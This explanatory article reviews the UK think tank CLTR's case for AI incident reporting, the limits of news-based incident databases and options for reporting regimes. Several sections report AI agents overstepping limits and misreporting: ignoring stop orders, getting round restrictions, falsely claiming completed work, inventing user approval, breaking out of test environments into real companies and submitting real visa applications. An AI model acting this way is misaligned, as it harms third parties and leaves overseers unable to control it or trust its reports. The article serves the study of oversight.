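# The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's case for AI incident reporting in the UK

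## What did the Centre for Long-Term Resilience propose in 2024, and why?

AI incident reporting means collecting accounts of harm that AI systems have caused, to find the causes and prevent a repeat. Aviation and medicine have long had similar systems. In June 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, published *AI incident reporting*, a policy paper by Tommy Shaffer Shane. He argued that the UK government had no effective system for reporting AI incidents and should build one, instead of finding out about new harms from the news. This account is based on the paper's executive summary.

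The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development or use of an AI system leads to actual harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could have led to harm but has not. A near miss is an event that came close to causing harm, such as when hospital software recommends a lethal dose and a pharmacist catches it. An incident reporting regime is the set of rules and institutions that determine who reports which events, to whom, how fast, and what happens to the reports afterwards. Some writers use *incident* more loosely. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), for instance, includes events that could have caused harm but did not, and Shaffer Shane uses the word in the summary without defining it.

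Reporting is mandatory when the law requires it and voluntary when a company or user chooses to do it. *The need for an effective AI incident reporting framework*, a forum post that summarises earlier work, adds a third type, citizen reporting, in which journalists and watchdog groups report what they find. Voluntary and citizen reporting miss many incidents because nobody has to report them. Mandatory reporting captures more, but it can miss events that do not fit the usual idea of an AI incident.

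CLTR is based in Whitehall, the part of London where the main ministries sit, and works on extreme risks, which it defines as high-impact threats with global reach. Examples include engineered pandemics, major accidents from AI in critical national infrastructure, and a gradual handover of important decisions to AI. Its founders thought that immediate political issues kept pulling policymakers away from long-term problems. The organisation draws on private-sector risk management, the academic study of global catastrophes, and some ideas from effective altruism, a movement that looks for problems which are important, neglected and tractable. In 2023 it had already published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a guide for UK policymakers, with CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. CLTR's focus on extreme risk helps explain why the 2024 paper puts wrongly marked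 exams and biological weapons on the same list, since small failures matter to it both in themselves and as early signs of large ones.

### The UK position in June 2024

Britain had no general AI statute. The Conservative government had explained why in February, in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to a public consultation. The government had set five non-statutory principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the right to contest a decision, and expected existing regulators to apply them in their own sectors with the powers they already had. Ministers had asked more than a dozen regulators, including those for medicines, energy and financial services, to publish their approach to AI by 30 April.

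The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a ministry that the government abolished in 2026, coordinated all this. It was building what it called a central function, with a team to monitor cross-sector risks and a register of them. The AI Safety Institute (the AI Security Institute since 2025) worked alongside it, testing the most advanced models with access that companies had voluntarily pledged. The government said that the institute "is not a regulator".

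Most of these measures were meant to anticipate problems. A risk register lists what might go wrong, and model tests check for dangerous capabilities. The government had also recommended nine safety processes to developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These included monitoring for misuse and giving outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities, but incident reporting was not one of the nine. Nobody in government was responsible for collecting reports of what had gone wrong across all sectors.

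According to Verdict's *New report calls for UK government to implement greater AI safety incident monitoring*, CLTR released the paper before the 4 July general election in the hope of influencing whoever formed the next government.

### What the reports would be for

Shaffer Shane cites more than 10,000 AI safety incidents that news outlets have recorded since 2014, a count from an OECD database of press coverage. She expects incidents to grow in number and scale as AI spreads. Other safety-critical industries collect and investigate such incidents, and the summary lists three uses for doing the same with AI.

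One reason for incident reporting is to give regulators feedback. Reports would show how AI causes harm in real settings, and regulators could then correct their rules. This argument is stronger in Britain than it would be elsewhere, because ministers had already said that they would legislate only once understanding of the risks had matured, and only if they lacked confidence in voluntary measures. It is hard to see how they could judge either point without steady evidence about failures.

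Incident reporting would also help speed up the response to a major incident, because a central body that learns of it early can coordinate the departments and regulators involved. Investigators would then look for root causes, at a slower pace, and share the lessons with other sectors. For example, a flaw in a hiring tool may also be present in a tool that sorts patients if both run on the same model.

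Last, Shaffer Shane wants the AI Safety Institute and the government's central risk team to use reports as early warnings of larger harms. The broad definition of an incident matters here because the best warnings are often near misses and hazards, which a regime limited to actual harm would exclude.

These uses place somewhat conflicting demands on a reporting system. Feedback needs many routine reports in a consistent format, while emergency response needs a few reports very quickly, even if they are incomplete. The summary does not rank the uses.

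### What DSIT would not see

The core of the case is a list of four kinds of incident that, in Shaffer Shane's view, DSIT would lack sight of.

Highly capable foundation models come first. These are large models that developers train on broad data and other firms adapt to many purposes. Shaffer Shane's examples of faults are bias and discrimination, and misaligned agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own and pursue something other than what people intended. One such fault could harm many people at once.

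Shaffer Shane next discusses the government's own use of AI in public services, where a failure could improperly cut off someone's benefits, contribute to a miscarriage of justice or give students the wrong exam results. The examples of misuse are a disinformation campaign and a detected attempt to develop a biological weapon. The OECD would class the weapons case as a hazard, not an incident, if it were detected in time, so Shaffer Shane evidently uses "incident" in the wider sense.

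The remaining kind of harm comes from AI companions, tutors and therapists. People trust these systems deeply and tell them a lot about themselves, and Shaffer Shane fears that this combination could lead to manipulation, radicalisation or dangerous advice. Shaffer Shane's example is a Belgian man who ended his own life in 2023 after an AI system encouraged him to do so.

Some British regulators already take incident reports, but Shaffer Shane finds that these are unlikely to capture the novel harms of frontier AI. The summary contains little argument for this finding. A better argument is in the UK government's consultation response from four months earlier. In it, the government conceded that general-purpose systems do not fit neatly within any one regulator's remit, and that a single flaw in one model could cause harm across the whole economy. It also observed that existing rules mostly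 apply to the organisations that deploy AI, which may be badly placed to identify the risks.

The response illustrates this with an invented accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool. The tool rejects a well-qualified candidate, Ms Smith, because the foreign foundation model underneath it learned from biased employment data. Equality law would probably hold the accountancy firm liable, even though it knows nothing about the model. The same problem affects reporting. The firm might report one unfair rejection to one regulator, a hospital using the same model might report something else to another, and neither regulator would have reason to connect the two reports.

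The argument is weaker for harms that fall clearly within one sector. For example, the medicines regulator can order unsafe medical devices off the market, and that power may well cover an AI therapist sold as treatment, though probably not a chatbot sold as a friend. The gap is therefore real but uneven, and Shaffer Shane's second recommendation is, in effect, to find out where it is largest.

### The three next steps

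Shaffer Shane recommends a system for government to report incidents in its own use of AI in public services, and calls this "low-hanging fruit". Reports could go directly to a government body, and possibly to the public. A simple first step would be to extend the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a standard form on which public bodies publish how and why they use algorithmic tools.

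ATRS had a head start because it had been in use since the beginning of 2022, and ministers had announced in February 2024 that every department would have to use it. It covers both AI tools and simpler statistical models, whether a public body builds them itself or, as the UK government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* notes, buys them from a supplier. According to OECD OPSI, the OECD's observatory of public-sector innovation, the detailed part of a record has five categories: who owns the tool, what it does and why, how humans oversee the decisions, the technical specifications and data, and the risks and mitigations. None of these is for incidents, so a record describes, usually in advance, what officials thought might go wrong, but has no set place to report what did go wrong.

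Adding incident reporting to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) would take more than an extra box on the form. An ATRS record describes a tool, whereas an incident report describes a particular event and has to be made soon afterwards. The commitment in the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* also covers only tools that significantly influence decisions with public impact. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (December 2024) sets out exemptions and how sensitive information is handled. An incident scheme built on the ATRS would have the same limits unless ministers set a different scope for it.

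The next recommendation is that the government commission the regulators, and consult outside experts, to confirm where the most worrying gaps are. Shaffer Shane wants to make sure that a regime covers the incidents that matter most, and to learn which people and incentives it would need in order to work. Incentives matter because the people who know most about a failure often have the most to lose from reporting it.

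Finally, DSIT should build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, perhaps with a pilot database. This would sit in the central function the department was already assembling. It would start with whichever gap proved most urgent in the consultation and could eventually take in all the reports UK regulators receive.

### A worked example

Suppose a department uses a model to score benefit claims for signs of fraud, and suspends payment when the score passes a threshold. After an update, the model starts flagging irregular but honest earnings, and several thousand people lose their payments. This example is hypothetical, but Computing's article on the paper, *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank*, mentions a similar case from the OECD's database, in which a government algorithm wrongly flagged some 200,000 people for possible benefit fraud.

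Under the arrangements in place in June 2024, each claimant could challenge the decision, and caseworkers would correct the errors one by one. The data protection regulator might look into the matter, as might the equality regulator if the errors mainly affected one group. An ATRS record, if the department had published one, would show that the tool existed. But no general rule required anyone to tell DSIT, and the pattern might go unnoticed until a charity or a journalist connected the cases.

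Under Shaffer Shane's system, the department itself would report the incident, probably through the official named in the ATRS record as the tool's owner. The summary does not name the government body that would receive the report, though DSIT's new unit is the natural candidate. Its staff could press the department to restore payments and suspend the tool, and could check other ATRS records to see who else had bought it. An investigation would follow, and might find that the update or the threshold was at fault, or that caseworkers had stopped questioning the scores. The findings would go into the database and to regulators in other sectors, and also to the AI Safety Institute if the fault lay in a general-purpose model.

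Much of that is inference, because the summary does not specify how reporting would work in practice. It sets no threshold of seriousness and no deadline, gives DSIT no power to order a tool switched off, and does not mention reports from claimants, who would notice the error first. It is also unclear whether the department would have to report anything if its testers had caught the error before any payments stopped.

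### How far the paper asks for mandatory reporting

In its published summary, the Centre does not propose a legal duty on AI companies to report incidents. The closest it comes is the scheme for public services, which would bind only government. Government can impose such a rule on its own departments without an Act of Parliament, as it did with ATRS. The Centre leaves the question of whether companies should have to report for the consultation with regulators and experts.

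The remedy does not match the diagnosis, because public-sector reporting deals with only one of the four blind spots. For the other three, private firms hold much of the evidence. For example, a developer can see in its own logs that someone is using its model for disinformation, and the maker of a companion app has the conversations. A DSIT unit with a database could receive reports from these firms, but it would not give them a reason to report. Shaffer Shane may have judged that an incoming government would act sooner on steps that needed no legislation. That would be a sensible tactic, but this reasoning does not appear in the summary.

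CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, had been more explicit in March 2024, when it asked for mandatory reporting in the United States. That same year the European Union, which Shaffer Shane cites among those who regard incident reporting as critical, included a reporting schedule backed by fines in its AI Act. CLTR's position has since changed. In a September 2025 report, discussed in the lawyer Tom Whittaker's article *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, it asked for requirements in a UK AI bill. British rules have changed less. In August 2026 *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 44 UK provisions across four areas of AI governance, only two of which concerned serious incident reporting.

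## What do news-based and voluntary records of AI incidents miss?

The 2024 paper's figure of more than 10,000 AI incidents comes from press coverage, which Shaffer Shane considers inadequate for learning about new harms. This may be a problem, depending on what the 10,000 entries are.

### What the 10,000 figure counts

The entries are varied and come from a database that the OECD now calls the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. In 2024, *Computing* cited a faked video of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, abusing his staff, and Network Rail's use of facial recognition on station passengers. Digital Watch's *CLTR urges UK government to create formal system for managing AI misuse* cites inaccurate pictures of Second World War soldiers generated by Google's Gemini model. Each entry counts once towards the total regardless of severity, so a fatal car crash adds no more than an inaccurate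 picture.

The OECD's *Event Registry data* explains how entries got there before November 2024. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, processed more than 150,000 English-language articles a day. Its software picked out the names in each sentence, such as companies, products and people. A language model then judged, for each pair of names, whether the sentence described an AI incident involving both. The OECD's example is a sentence about a Tesla on Autopilot that failed to stop at a junction, hit a parked car and killed a 22-year-old. The pairs in that sentence include Tesla with Autopilot and Autopilot with the victim.

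Event Registry defined AI broadly, to include any system that takes over part of a decision people used to make, even a simple statistical credit score. It also counted potential harm as well as actual harm, because one of its four severity grades was for hazards, which could be hypothetical or in the future. So not all of the 10,000 are AI incidents under the definition the OECD adopted in May 2024, which requires actual harm.

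On test sentences, the model found 90% of the incidents, and 89% of the sentences it flagged did describe incidents. The 90% covers only incidents already described in news text, so it does not measure how many events reach the news. The 89% may overstate the model's accuracy on daily news. The test set held 245 sentences about incidents and 94 that only resembled them, and the scores imply that the model accepted about 27 of the 94. Such misleading sentences probably outnumber real incidents in the daily news, in which case false entries could make up well over 11% of the database. A companion model that labelled the type of harm was right only 57% of the time.

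The OECD has since changed the method and describes the new one in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Event Registry now groups articles about the same occurrence into an "event". A small language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label the individual articles in the same way, and the event gets the most common label. Another model writes the title and summary, and compares each new entry with the ten most similar existing ones to catch duplicates. The OECD is relabelling its older entries the same way, so the total behind the 2024 figure may have changed.

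The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* takes in roughly 1,000 AI-related events a day. The OECD gives conflicting figures for how many incidents and hazards the monitor identifies from them, about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. The monitor's public listings had about 16,358 entries in mid-July 2026 and about 18,712 at the end of October, an increase of 21 a day if the relabelling did not affect the total.

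The newest entries in that later listing are as varied as those of 2024. One, which the monitor labels a hazard, is about Poland's purchase of military drones. In another, a robot guided by an AI agent injected a live mouse's brain, which the monitor labels an incident although nobody reported harm. Two entries dated 30 October cover the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to one, the hackers used AI to launder the money, and according to the other, AI had no part in the hack.

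The OECD acknowledges these weaknesses. It describes the database as an "automated media discourse monitor", does not verify the articles, and accepts that the entries are probably only a subset of all incidents and hazards. Its paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, which is a sensible use of data about the press. The OECD also notes that incidents have lately received more coverage but make up a shrinking share of all AI news, though neither trend shows whether AI is doing more harm.

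Shaffer Shane argues that news is an inadequate source but also cites a count based on it. This is consistent if the count is used only to show that AI often goes wrong. Even if half of the entries were hazards, duplicates or mistakes, thousands of real failures would remain. The count can't be used to tell how common failures are, whether they are becoming more frequent, or which kinds matter most. Shaffer Shane mostly respects this limit, since the forecast of more incidents is based on the spread of AI and not on the trend in the database. But the count is not evidence that the news misses anything, so that claim needs separate support.

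### Records that people compile

The AI Incident Database relies more on people than on software. Members of the public submit reports, and editors decide which become numbered incidents. Atherton (2026) reported in *AI Incident Roundup* that 148 new incident numbers were added from May through July 2026, the last of them 1618. The OECD's total was about ten times as high that summer. Part of the gap must come from the OECD's inclusion of hazards, and part probably comes from the AI Incident Database's reliance on human labour. According to CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, the incident databases of 2024 relied mainly on citizens' reports, volunteer data entry and unsteady donations.

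Databases that accept submissions still depend on the press, because people often learn of an incident by reading about it in the news. *Scheming in the wild*, a later CLTR paper (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), notes that existing databases draw heavily, and sometimes exclusively, on news reports.

Still, public records have advantages. They cost little, need no new law, and don't require a company's agreement to each entry. Readers can check entries against the articles behind them, and other researchers can build on the records. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to sort reports from the AI Incident Database under five classification schemes, and a pilot study that compared eight such models with expert reviewers. A confidential government register would be much harder to reuse in this way, and harder for outsiders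 to correct.

### Where events drop out

An event may never reach a public record for several reasons. The only trace may be in the developer's logs, which outsiders can't see. An employee who notices it may be bound by confidentiality, and a user may take the failure for an ordinary bug. Someone whose benefits stop may not know that a model was involved.

Journalists may not report an event even if people talk about it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect them to favour cases that are novel or emotive, centre on a human story or involve a measurable harm such as a death. A coding tool that quietly exceeds its permissions meets none of these criteria. They also point out that reports can take days, weeks or months to enter a database, which is too slow for an emergency.

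Duplicates can inflate the count. The OECD adds articles to an event for only four days, and warns that its system is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. A case that returns to the news when someone sues could therefore be counted twice. Conversely, the OECD's entry *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) covers more than 300 incidents, because the press reported them as one story.

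Even a complete list of incidents would not show how often they occur per use. Calculating that rate requires knowing how much people use the systems, and the companies hold most of that information. If incidents doubled in a year while use tripled, AI would be causing more harm in total but less per use. A count of incidents would show only the increase, and a regulator might respond differently if it also knew the rate had fallen.

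### CLTR's own attempt: the Loss of Control Observatory

CLTR has since tried to collect incidents without relying on news reports. Its Loss of Control Observatory, funded by the AI Security Institute, searches social media for evidence that users have posted. Loss of control here means an AI system acting outside its operators' instructions or oversight. Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked in particular for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that developers or users did not intend. They also counted behaviour that was only covert or only unintended, because it might be a precursor to scheming. Their incidents need not have caused harm, so their definition is wider than the OECD's.

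The researchers first collected 3,391,950 posts made on X, formerly Twitter, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, included a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and carried either an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. A cheap language model, instructed to keep doubtful cases, then reduced these to 183,420. Those were posts that might contain evidence of scheming, though the paper's abstract calls them transcripts of conversations with AI systems.

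A stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then read each post with its images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. The researchers instructed it to choose the lower score when in doubt and to assume an ordinary error if one was as likely as scheming. Only 895 posts, fewer than one in 200, scored 5 or more. After the researchers merged posts about the same event, 698 incidents remained.

The model gave 516 of the 698 incidents a score of 5, the lowest that passed, which means that the evidence was clear but partial, the behaviour was minor, or there was some doubt about credibility. One incident scored 8 and none scored 9. To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. Their agreement with each other was 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. This suggests the scoring was consistent, though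 the sample was small and the researchers chose the posts. Claude is also one of the systems whose behaviour the posts describe.

In many of the cases, an AI agent ignored an order to stop, got round a restriction or falsely claimed to have done work. Some agents invented the user's approval. The harm was mostly minor or reversible, but the exceptions included permanent data loss. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concede that the more serious cases may show incompetence rather than scheming, since an agent that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood its instructions.

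The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise that drew attention. Because more posting can look like more incidents, they also measured the growth in two broader groups of posts. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. A general increase in complaints therefore does not explain the result.

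This does not show that the models became more prone to scheming. Companies released several new AI agents during those months, so more people were giving AI tasks in which this sort of failure can occur. Users may also have learned to post better evidence. Someone who would only have described a problem in October might have attached a screenshot by February, and only the post with the screenshot could be counted. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that their method cannot separate these explanations.

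The later figures don't climb as steadily as the fivefold rise suggests. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese technology site's account of a CLTR report of 28 August, gives 158 incidents for June 2026, 306 for July and 338 for the 30 days to 7 August. The last figure is 11.3 a day, against an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. June's figure is about 5 a day, so the count had halved since March, and most of July's near-doubling was a return to the earlier level. The headline gives the total of 1,664 as the number for 2026, but the article describes it as everything the Observatory had identified by 9 August. The article's description is the safer reading, since CLTR's data start in October 2025.

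Another limit is that anyone can forge a screenshot, although the researchers consider links to shared conversations much more reliable. They compare their data to the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients report reactions to medicines. In both cases, no single report is certain, but a cluster of them is worth investigating.

Gaps in coverage are a more serious problem for the policy argument. Many users of X are technology professionals, so the Observatory probably records too many incidents involving coding agents and too few involving consumer chatbots, health care, education and government. Several of the 2024 paper's main concerns fall in those neglected areas. A parent whose child has confided in an AI companion is unlikely to post the conversation, and a benefit claimant usually has no transcript to post.

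### How large is the missing share?

The Observatory offers some direct evidence that existing records are incomplete. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database held "only a small fraction" of the incidents they found. They think the true rate of such behaviour is almost certainly higher than their own data suggest, but that nobody can tell how much higher without the developers' internal monitoring data. The OECD also accepts that its monitor probably covers only a subset of incidents, but gives no percentage.

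The claim that most incidents are missed is therefore an inference. It is very plausible for small failures of AI agents, which happen in private and rarely interest journalists. It is less plausible for deaths and large public scandals, which the press has strong reasons to cover, although the role of an AI system in them may not become public.

Statisticians can estimate how many cases two incomplete lists both miss from how much the lists overlap. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one list has 700 cases, another has 150, and 10 appear on both. The second list includes one in 70 of the cases on the first. If it includes the same share of all cases, there must be about 10,500 in total. Researchers could try this calculation on the Observatory and the AI Incident Database if they first agreed on a common definition of an incident.

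The estimate would probably be too low, because dramatic cases are likely to appear on both lists, making the overlap larger than it would be by chance. No adjustment can make the method account for events that had no chance of getting onto either list, such as those recorded only in a developer's logs.

### What only the developer could know

In July 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that AI systems it was testing had hacked into three outside companies earlier in the year, undetected (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other*, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed a similar case just over a week before. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

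Journalists and the AI Incident Database had no information about the intrusions until Anthropic disclosed them. The Observatory would probably have missed them too, because it depends on users posting what they have seen and filters out cases from experiments and tests. Yet the intrusions affected real companies, and the OECD's definition of an incident explicitly covers harm from AI development as well as use.

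Anthropic could also explain the events in a way that outsiders could not. Its later assessment identified two recurring problems: its model, Claude, tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. In the worst case, one model, Claude Mythos 5, went to great lengths to upload malicious software to a public repository used by programmers around the world. A victim's security team might have traced the intrusion, but it could hardly have discovered that the model had dismissed signs that its target was real.

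Voluntary disclosure achieved a good deal in this case. Anthropic published an account of its own failures, with a diagnosis that other developers can use, and arranged for METR, an independent evaluation group, to work with it for an initial eight weeks. But Anthropic also decided when to look, what to publish and how long the public would wait. Other developers may have had similar incidents. If a developer has disclosed nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it had no incidents, never checked its logs, or checked them and kept the results to itself.

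## What would a reporting duty have to contain to work?

A law could oblige developers to disclose intrusions like those of 2026, but it would not by itself make them search their logs, write candidly about what they found or correct the fault. If developers didn't do these things, a government register might be little better than an archive of press reports. The case for expecting more relies on comparisons with other industries. Shaffer Shane told the Guardian, in remarks quoted by Computing, that incident reporting had played a "transformative role" in aviation and medicine.

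### What aviation and medicine show

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries. The voluntary system with the best reputation is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation. The reports don't identify the people who made them, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use them to punish anyone. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway therefore has little to lose by reporting it.

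Some reports are voluntary, but airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to the FAA, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. The board has no regulatory power and lets outside parties take part in its investigations. Companies have a reason to cooperate because taking part gives them access to information about the incident.

Hospitals show why near misses matter. In one study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A duty limited to major harm would have excluded almost all of them. Healthcare also shows the weakness of relying on goodwill. CSET found that voluntary reporting there missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. By one estimate, 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the American regulator's database for drugs and medical devices,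 come from manufacturers that are legally required to report.

Copying the aviation system does not guarantee the same result. The US railway regulator set up a close imitation, also run by NASA, but only 23 of 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

A large number of reports doesn't prove that fewer people died, either. Wei and Heim credit the aviation system with revealing hazards that no other source had shown, which is a more modest achievement than "transformative" suggests. Their clearest measured effect comes from cybersecurity, where laws requiring firms to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms took more care. If so, the benefit came mainly from deterrence rather than the learning that Shaffer Shane emphasises.

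AI also lacks some of the conditions that helped incident reporting work in aviation. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. A general-purpose model can fail in a bank, a school or a hospital, so a reporting system agreed within one industry would not cover all its failures.

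Causes are harder to establish too. Investigators can examine a broken part, but they often can't determine why a model acted as it did. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, warn that some training methods reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. Definitions of an AI incident also remain unsettled. The Future Society (2026), reporting on a policy conference called the Athens Roundtable, describes them as "inconsistent and unclear".

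### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system into seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning to prevent failures; accountability for harm |
| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, outside individuals and organisations, companies, their employees, governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm event |
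| Enforcement | Voluntary, mandatory |
| Anonymity of reporters | Open, confidential, anonymous |
| Action after a report | Information sharing, disclosure, audit, regulatory action |

The choice of goal limits most of the others. Learning depends on candour, and people are less candid when a report may lead to a fine, but accountability requires that some reports have consequences. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both goals, and suggest that governments may need a separate system for each. In Britain the AI Security Institute could plausibly collect voluntary reports, as NASA does in aviation, since it has technical staff and is not a regulator. Another body would receive the mandatory reports. But the institute relies on companies for access to their models and might hesitate to press them.

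The duty to report should fall on the people who hold the evidence. The American system for pesticides draws on farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and state governments, because each sees a different part of the harm. With AI, the developer has the logs, the business using the model knows the setting, and the victim knows what happened next. It also matters who receives the reports, because a regulator may avoid seeking ones that would reflect badly on its own work.

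Safety incidents harm people outside the system, while security incidents are attacks on the system itself. Officials may need to restrict details of a security weakness because those details can help attackers, but safety lessons are most useful when shared widely. Most existing safety reporting systems do not accept reports about rights. A British regime copied from aviation could therefore miss discrimination and wrongly stopped benefits, both of which Shaffer Shane wanted the government to see.

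How early to collect reports depends partly on how terms such as "hazard" are defined. Wei and Heim use "hazard" to mean a flaw in a system, while the OECD uses it to mean an event. In Wei and Heim's scheme, a hazard becomes a "situation" when something in the outside world exposes it, and the situation may then become a near miss or a harm event.

A reporting threshold based on harm would exclude an episode at Anthropic that Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A model in testing was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over several months. Officials processed none of them, and the department found no compromise of its systems. Yet the model had gone from a test to a real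 organisation's website, as others had in the more damaging intrusions, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

Reporting is usually mandatory for deaths and serious injuries and voluntary for less severe incidents. A mandate needs careful wording because companies exploit gaps. Some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and firms then did not disclose these breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

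Anonymity mainly helps individuals who fear retaliation, such as employees reporting their employer. When the law requires a company to report an incident, the authorities normally know which company it is, though they may keep the name confidential. Whether anyone learns from the report depends on what the authorities do with it, and Wei and Heim found that there were still no agreed methods for investigating AI incidents.

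### Competing designs

In their report for CSET, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase argue that mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports each have gaps and should be used together. One government authority would set minimum requirements for all three, and agencies in each sector would adapt them. Every report would contain a common set of information, so that analysts could combine reports from different sectors. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents. Dixon and Frase also suggest collecting some technical data automatically, so that less depends on someone choosing to write a report.

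In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) build on the "adverse event" systems through which regulators learn that a drug or medical device has harmed someone. They would begin with a short list of severe events that the main developers must report, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches. Users and firms that build on the models could report other problems voluntarily. Officials would revise the list as they learned more, much as California has amended its data-breach law to cover biometric identifiers. This would be less burdensome to start than Dixon and Frase's design, but the government would initially learn of an unfamiliar kind of harm only if somebody chose to report it.

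Ortega (2025) proposes a narrower regime in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*. Before releasing a frontier system, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable risk. One claim might be that the system cannot help certain attackers carry out certain cyberattacks. Any later event that weakened such a claim would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could help contain the threat, investigate with extensive access to the system, and order every relevant developer to improve its procedures.

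Ortega's scheme answers the problem of definition precisely, because each developer states in advance what would prove it wrong. But it also encourages developers to write cautious, vague claims that few events could weaken, so officials would have to scrutinise each case before release. The scheme leaves out most of the 2024 paper's concerns, including unfair decisions and harmful AI companions. It also begins at public release, though Ortega notes that developers could in principle write the cases earlier to cover internal use.

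CLTR has moved some way in this direction. In September 2025 it published *Preparing for AI security incidents*, also by Shaffer Shane, which contains 34 proposals by TIME's count. According to Nathan Gevao of the law firm Burges Salmon, the report recommends a UK AI bill that would make companies report serious incidents to the government. The bill would also give ministers emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. The wider framework is modelled on Britain's approach to biological security and aims to anticipate threats, prevent them, rehearse a response and act quickly in a crisis.

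The 2025 report adds a duty on companies to report incidents and the power to act on those reports, both of which the 2024 summary lacked. Shaffer Shane told TIME that without new powers ministers might pull levers and find them "not really attached to anything". But the duty covers serious security incidents, and a companion app that manipulates a teenager might not qualify. The earlier paper's proposals for public services and routine learning would still be needed.

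In February 2026 CLTR turned to failures that can happen without anyone misusing the system. A copy of its AI page on Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists a prototype of the Loss of Control Observatory, dated 2 February, and *How the UK Government can govern the risk of loss of control*, dated 3 February. The Observatory adds a means of detection to the 2024 proposal. Companies can report only what they notice, and an outside search gives officials some way to check whether companies are noticing enough.

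### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face during a security evaluation that lacked adequate safeguards. The breach tested two existing reporting regimes.

California's law, SB 53, requires frontier developers to report certain safety and security incidents to the state. State officials judged that the breach fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to Zaheed Kara's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief of September 2026.

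OpenAI did notify the authorities in the European Union, whose rules are more detailed. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies, developers that sign the EU's code of practice must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep the records for at least five years. Their reports must explain the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause.

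The developer therefore investigates itself. Kara points out that EU rules do not require an independent external investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Some of the recent incidents, including this one, led to voluntary investigations that produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions open. Kara concludes that current regimes do not reliably ensure that developers report such incidents, that independent experts investigate them, or that the industry becomes safer as a result.

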